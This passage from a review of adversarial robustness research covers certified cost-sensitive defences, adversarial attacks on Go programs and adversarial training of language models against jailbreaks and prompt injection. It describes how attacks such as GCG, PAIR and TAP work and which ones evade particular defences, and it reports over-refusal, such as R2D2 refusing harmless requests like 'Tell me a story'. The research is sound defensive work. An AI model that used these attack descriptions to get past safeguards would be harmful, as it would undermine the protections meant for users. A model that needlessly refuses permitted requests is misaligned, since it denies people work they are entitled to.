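The first of those results also implies that the unrestricted PGD attack missed some errors that the targeted one found. The same network was 25.0% accurate against the unrestricted attacker, who can do everything the restricted one can and so should have been at least as successful. The accuracies against unrestricted attackers may therefore be slightly too high.

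### Learning the goal from past attacks

Ehrenberg and colleagues also tried to reconstruct an attacker's goal from earlier attacks. Using only an adversarially trained network's wrong answers, they identified 90.0% of the targets when each class had one target and 76.7% when each had three. They identified all the targets when they knew the exact change made to each image. A defender rarely knows this change, because working it out requires the original image as well as the altered one.

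Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, prove a limit on what a defender can infer about an attacker from an observed attack. They describe an attacker by what it knows about the model, which changes it can make and what it wants. For a linear model, they show that a defender can assume any two of these and still find a third that explains the attack. If an attacker leaves a feature alone, for example, the defender can't tell from the attack alone whether the feature was too hard to change or the attacker had nothing to gain by changing it.

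A defender may not need to know the attacker's exact knowledge or goals. Choi and colleagues trained defences against attackers inferred from past attacks and compared them with defences that used the true attacker. When they inferred the attacker's knowledge, the defence achieved 89% to 100% of the improvement gained by using the true attacker. On one set of handwritten digits it achieved over 95%, although the inferred knowledge was barely closer to the truth than the starting guess. When they inferred the attacker's goals, the defence achieved 72% to 105%, compared with 15% to 20% for a defence that had the same background information but no observed attacks.

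These are large shares of small improvements, since knowing the attacker's true goal raised the probability that the model gave to the right answer by only 0.02 to 0.03. Perfect information about the attacker's capabilities, which include its costs, helped so little in these experiments that Choi and colleagues drew no conclusion. Their defender also knew the unaltered inputs and the mathematical form of the attacker's problem, so it only had to fill in the numbers.

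### Certifying protection against the errors that matter

A defender can avoid guessing what the attacker wants by asking which errors would do harm. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang and Evans, 2018) does this with a cost matrix, where "cost" means harm to the model's owner, not the attacker's expenses. The entry for classes j and k is the harm done when the model mistakes j for k, and it is zero if the defender doesn't need to prevent that error.

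The matrix looks like Ehrenberg's table of attacker gains, but a mistake about the attacker's goal matters less here because the defender has already judged errors outside the protected set to be harmless. This holds only if the harms in the matrix are correct, and the defence still depends on the assumed size and kind of change.

Zhang and Evans also certify their protection, meaning that they prove no change within the budget can cause the harmful errors. Their method doesn't scale to large networks and images. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing*, replaced it with one that does. Randomised smoothing adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. If p₁ is the share of copies that get the correct answer and p₂ the share for the runner-up, no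 change with an L2 size below

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big]$$

can alter the result. Xin and colleagues replace p₂ with the share of the most common *harmful* answer. Suppose σ is 0.5, the correct answer gets 70% of the votes, a harmless wrong answer 25% and the most common harmful one 2%. The standard radius is 0.30, while the cost-sensitive radius is 0.64. Changes between those two sizes might produce the harmless error but can't produce a harmful one. Xin and colleagues prove that the new radius is never smaller than the old one, and the two are equal when every wrong answer is harmful. In practice the shares come from a finite sample of noisy copies, so the certificate holds with a stated confidence rather than with certainty.

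They also train networks to enlarge this radius, with a method called Margin-CS. On CIFAR-10, with a required radius of 0.5, the shares of relevant images certified against the harmful errors were:

| Harmful errors | Best standard training (%) | Best training with extra weight on the relevant class (%) | Margin-CS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class taken for one other | 58.0 | 80.4 | 92.4 |
| One class taken for any of several others | 45.2 | 75.3 | 80.4 |
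| One class taken for anything else | 27.3 | 53.5 | 54.8 |

Overall accuracy was about 67%, no lower than with standard training. Simply giving more weight to the relevant class produces most of the improvement, and the specialised method adds most when only one error matters. In a comparison on a single harmful error, at a smaller radius, Margin-CS certified 93.5% of images and the older method of Zhang and Evans certified 92.4%. Margin-CS had much higher overall accuracy, at 80.9% compared with 61.2%.

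In a harder, medical test, Xin and colleagues trained networks to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones and counted a missed malignant lesion as ten times as harmful as a false alarm. With only two classes, each image has just one wrong answer, so the new radius equals the standard one and any gain has to come from training. Margin-CS raised the certified share from 21.1%, the best result from standard training, to 34.4%. When nobody attacked, it also found 41.3% of the malignant lesions, up from 25.0%, but still missed more than half.

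## 2022 to 2026: game players and language models trained against known attacks

The defender of a fraud detector can list what a fraudster might change, but a Go player can make any legal move, and someone attacking a language model can type any text. Nobody can capture those options in a useful norm ball or search them thoroughly, so defenders train on known attacks. The inclusion rule then guarantees little, because the next attack may lie outside what the training covered.

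### A blind spot in Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program at the time of these tests, learns by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained only to beat KataGo. This program won 97% of its games against KataGo, although it loses to human amateurs. It lures KataGo into surrounding a small group with a ring of stones, then captures the whole ring because KataGo does not detect the danger. People who know about this "cyclic" attack can easily defend against it.

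Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). Go looked like a favourable case because a perfect player would be both strong and robust, so a program need not play worse to become robust. For each defence, the team trained new attackers against a frozen copy of the defended program. The attackers could see how the program would respond to any position but couldn't read its weights.

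KataGo's developers had built the first defence. From December 2022 they started a small share of KataGo's practice games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions that showed the attack. They later added positions from newer attacks. In the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo against it, for nine rounds. KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, without adversarial training, to test whether the convolutional design had caused the weakness.

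The results depend on how much the program searches before each move, measured in "visits". KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits.

| Defended program | Known attacks win (%) | New attacker | Visits | New attacker wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0 | Non-cyclic | 512 | 91 |
| | | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 0 and 3 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75 |
| | | Same attacker | 65,536 | 56 |
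| Nine rounds of training | Under 5 | Attacker from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59 |
| | | Same attacker | 65,536 | 42 |
| | | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81 |
| | | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78 |

Training on a known attack worked almost perfectly against that attack. After KataGo's developers added positions from the two attackers that had beaten the December 2023 version, those attackers' win rates fell from 91% to 0% and from 65% to 3%. But Tseng and colleagues then adapted an older attacker to the new version with 293 GPU-days of further training, less than 1% of the about 41,500 GPU-days used to train KataGo.

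Nearly all the new attackers still used a ring, but they varied its size, its place on the board and the shape of the group inside it. These differences hardly matter to a human, because capturing the inner group first defeats all the cyclic attacks. The networks seem to have learned to recognise particular shapes without learning the general danger, so a mismatch can arise even within one family of attacks.

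The nine rounds helped more than the 59% suggests. The attacker that reached 59% was trained after KataGo's last round and descended from eight earlier attackers, each trained against an earlier version of the defended program. An outsider would not have had those versions. Two attackers trained separately won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues are right to be cautious about this result, because the original attacker also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked.

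The program lost some of its ordinary strength over the nine rounds. With equal search, the final version lost 66% of its games against the undefended version it started from. Since robust play need not be weaker in Go, the training method must have caused the decline.

More rounds might have helped, but attacks on a Go program take a lot of computation. The nine rounds took 282 GPU-days for the defender and 5,114 for the attackers. With images, a defender can compute a new attack on every training example in a few gradient steps.

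### Adversarial training with prompts

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway. In training, the simulated attacker turns a harmful request x into a prompt x̃ that makes a particular harmful answer ŷ as likely as possible. The defender then adjusts the model to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})+\log f_\theta(\hat{y}\mid\tilde{x})\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_\theta(y'\mid x')\big]$$

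where f is the probability that the model gives to an answer and y is a refusal. The first term makes the refusal more likely and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The last term rewards good answers y′ to ordinary questions x′. Without it, the model could reach a low loss by refusing everything.

The attacker's prompt need not resemble the original request, so there is no natural budget ε. Defenders have chosen training attacks in several ways, most recently by using a second language model to generate new ones.

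### Attackers that learn alongside the model

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) presents AdvGame, which trains an attacking model and a defending model against each other. The paper also tests the trained defender against three attacks that were not used in training. PAIR and TAP use a language model to write and refine readable prompts. GCG uses the target's gradients to choose a string of tokens (words and word fragments) to add to the request. PAIR succeeded 9.1% of the time, TAP 12.8% and GCG 24.4%, compared with 9.7% for the attacking model from training.

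Protection carried over well to PAIR and TAP, which produce readable prompts like those AdvGame is mainly meant to stop. GCG succeeded about two and a half times as often as the attacker used in training. The defended model was still more robust than the baselines, but its advantage was largest against PAIR and TAP.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) also trains the attacker and defender in turns, and it mixes harmful and harmless requests in each of the defender's batches. It rewards the defender for helping with the harmless ones, which again discourages blanket refusal.

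A learning attacker can also become repetitive, which is the subject of *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026). In each update, its attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and the successful ones later become training examples for the defender. If the attacker settles on a few tricks, the defender trains only on those. *REPLICANT* gave the same explanation for why malware detectors trained on its greedy attack were weak.

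*PIPETTE* (2026) studies AI agents, which act on text from web pages and other tools. Its threat model includes a mismatch between the attacks used in training and those the agent faces once deployed. The defender collects prompt injections by attacking the model before hardening it, while the deployed attacker can learn from the hardened model's responses. *PIPETTE* also measures how often the agent still completes the user's task under attack, since an agent that stops working is no use to the user even if it is safe.

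### Training on one automated prompt search

The best-documented comparisons date from 2024 and used small open models, so their success rates are weak evidence about current systems. The comparisons are still useful for showing which kinds of robustness transfer.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, trained a model on GCG alone. One GCG attack took 20 minutes on a powerful GPU, far too long to repeat for every training example. Their method, R2D2, therefore keeps a pool of 180 attacks. At each step it improves eight of them slightly against the current model and trains on the results, and from time to time it restarts a fifth of the pool for variety. They compared the trained model with Zephyr 7B, a similar model without this defence. Attack success rates in per cent were:

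| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | 69.5 | 5.5 |
| AutoPrompt, another token search | 60.5 | 5.5 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| AutoDAN, a genetic search | 75.0 | 17.0 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 |
| TAP prompts made for another model | 69.3 | 54.3 |

R2D2, trained on token strings, remained weak against readable rewritings, while AdvGame, trained on readable prompts, was weakest against token strings. The two started from different models, so the individual figures aren't comparable, but both models resisted attacks like those they were trained on better than other kinds.

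PAIR and TAP may get past R2D2 because they reword the harmful request itself, whereas GCG, AutoDAN and most human jailbreaks leave it intact and add text around it. *MixAT* (2025) draws a similar line between attacks that rephrase a request and attacks that add optimised tokens. Mazeika and colleagues instead blame the difference between PAIR or TAP and GCG, the training attack. That explanation is less likely, because human jailbreaks don't look much like GCG's strings either, and R2D2 stopped most of them. Adapting to the target also matters little, since TAP prompts prepared for another model still worked more than half the time.

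R2D2's responses to harmless requests support this explanation. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered when they phrased the request politely. Harmful requests followed the same pattern. The model had apparently learned to refuse blunt commands, which is how most requests in its safety training were worded.

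Standard tests had not revealed this. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.5 for a similar model, which looks like a small loss. Many other usefulness tests leave out the chat template, the formatting that marks a user's message, while safety tests include it. A model can therefore look safe with the template and useful without it, even if it is not both in the same format.

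### Training on perturbed word embeddings

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. CAT, a method from Xhonneux and colleagues, lets the simulated attacker directly shift every embedding in a harmful request by a small L2 distance, and finds the worst shift in ten gradient steps. They calculate that CAT and a variant called CAPO need at least 299 times less computation than R2D2.

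No user can type a shifted embedding, just as no real card is half Visa and half MasterCard. But the relaxed set used to train the fraud detector was meant to contain every real attack, and the embedding set doesn't. It allows shifts of only 5% to 10% of an average embedding's size, which is probably too little to turn one word into another, and it can't add words. Any protection against GCG, AutoDAN or PAIR must therefore transfer from training on embedding shifts.

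Training did transfer to other attacks in some cases. PAIR succeeded on 10% of harmful requests against Zephyr trained with CAT, and on 40% against Zephyr trained with R2D2. Phi-3-Mini, a small model, resisted every GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attack in the main test after training with CAPO. But the test had only 40 requests, so this result is consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 7%. PAIR still had a high success rate against two of the models trained with CAT.

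Without the attack, the same training did not improve robustness. Training with one gradient step worked about as well as training with ten, though it reduced usefulness slightly more. One-step training can cause a collapse in image networks, but no such collapse was reported here.

As with images, training with larger perturbations made models more robust but lowered their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. CAT did slightly worse than R2D2 on standard usefulness tests but refused far fewer harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. Their p-value of 0.0075 fits a sample of only about four models.

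Later theory offers reasons for the transfer. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer and derives a bound on its error under prompt attacks. The bound falls as the embedding perturbations used in training grow. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related result for attacks that add strings of tokens. Training on strings of one length can protect against strings whose length grows with the square of the training length, so a model trained on short strings could resist much longer ones. The inclusion rule does not guarantee this.

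Embedding attacks remain popular because prompt searches are slow, as *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) notes. *MixAT* adds some prompt attacks to the embedding attacks, with a similar running time.

### Training on internal activations

The attack can also start deeper inside the network. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into its early layers f and its later layers g, and solved

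$$\min_\theta\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta),\,y_i\big)$$

This is the usual min-max problem with the change δ applied to the activations, the numbers passed from one layer to the next. Deeper layers represent more abstract concepts, so a small change there might imitate an attack that nobody has yet found an input for. Like variation regularisation for images, the method aims for robustness to unforeseen attacks.

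Casper and colleagues report curves of the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy instead of attack success rates, and they did not test jailbreaks. On ImageNet photographs under 18 attacks left out of training, latent training improved the area under this curve by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. On text that people had written to fool a classifier of violent content, the advantage was only 1.1%. Ordinary adversarial training made most saved versions of the image network less robust to the unseen attacks.

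The researchers also tried to remove trojans, hidden triggers planted in training data that make a model misbehave. The defender didn't know the triggers. Latent training removed trojans from a Llama 2 language model better than embedding training did on one dataset, but worse on another. In some configurations, both methods made the trojan harder to remove. Latent training was also less predictable, and its results depended heavily on the choice of layer.

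Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, then applied the idea to jailbreaks. Their simulated attacker pushes the activations in four layers towards a particular harmful answer, and they combined this with embedding attacks and ordinary refusal training. None of the attacks in the test was part of training. For Llama 3 8B, the results in per cent were:

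| | Original model | Refusal training only | With embedding and activation attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR succeeds | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| AutoPrompt succeeds | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG succeeds | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Complies with harmless requests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| MMLU score | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |

Refusal training alone produced most of the improvement on every attack except PAIR, which became more successful. Adding the simulated attacks reversed that increase but lowered the MMLU score by about two and a half points. The Llama 3 experiment had no version with embedding attacks alone, so it can't show how much the activation attacks contributed.

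Sheshadri's team also trained Llama 2 with R2D2. The resulting model complied with 93.8% of harmless requests, compared with 97.6% for the original model and 96.2% for the version trained with the team's own method. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 version of Zephyr refused harmless requests much more often. Needless refusals may therefore depend more on the training data and the starting model than on the use of GCG.

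These low success rates also call for some caution. Sheshadri and colleagues still found jailbreaks by hand. They also estimate that in some cases most of the successes their automatic judge recorded may have been false positives, so the true rates could be lower. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven models and found that even their ranking changed with how success was measured.

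### What an attack costs and what it is worth

R2D2, CAT and latent adversarial training all simulate an attacker who wants a harmful answer, but none models what the attacker spends or gains. It is unclear whether anyone has trained a language model against a simulated attacker that includes these.

The Go research comes closest to measuring the resources an attacker needs. Tseng and colleagues define a program's training-compute robustness as the least computation needed to train an attacker that beats it at a chosen rate. Experiments can only give an upper limit, because an attack that needs less computation may exist. For a win rate of half, the robustness cannot exceed the computation needed to train the program itself, because a retrained copy would win half the games against it. The measure applies to a program that has already been trained, and it was not used to choose which attacks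 the defences were trained against.

For language models, even a rough estimate of the effort each attack takes could change which attacks a defender trains on. GCG needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations for one attack, while PAIR is designed to work in about twenty queries. R2D2 thus protected its model well against GCG, the attack that takes far more effort, but left it open to PAIR. Some harmful answers are also worth far more to an attacker than others.
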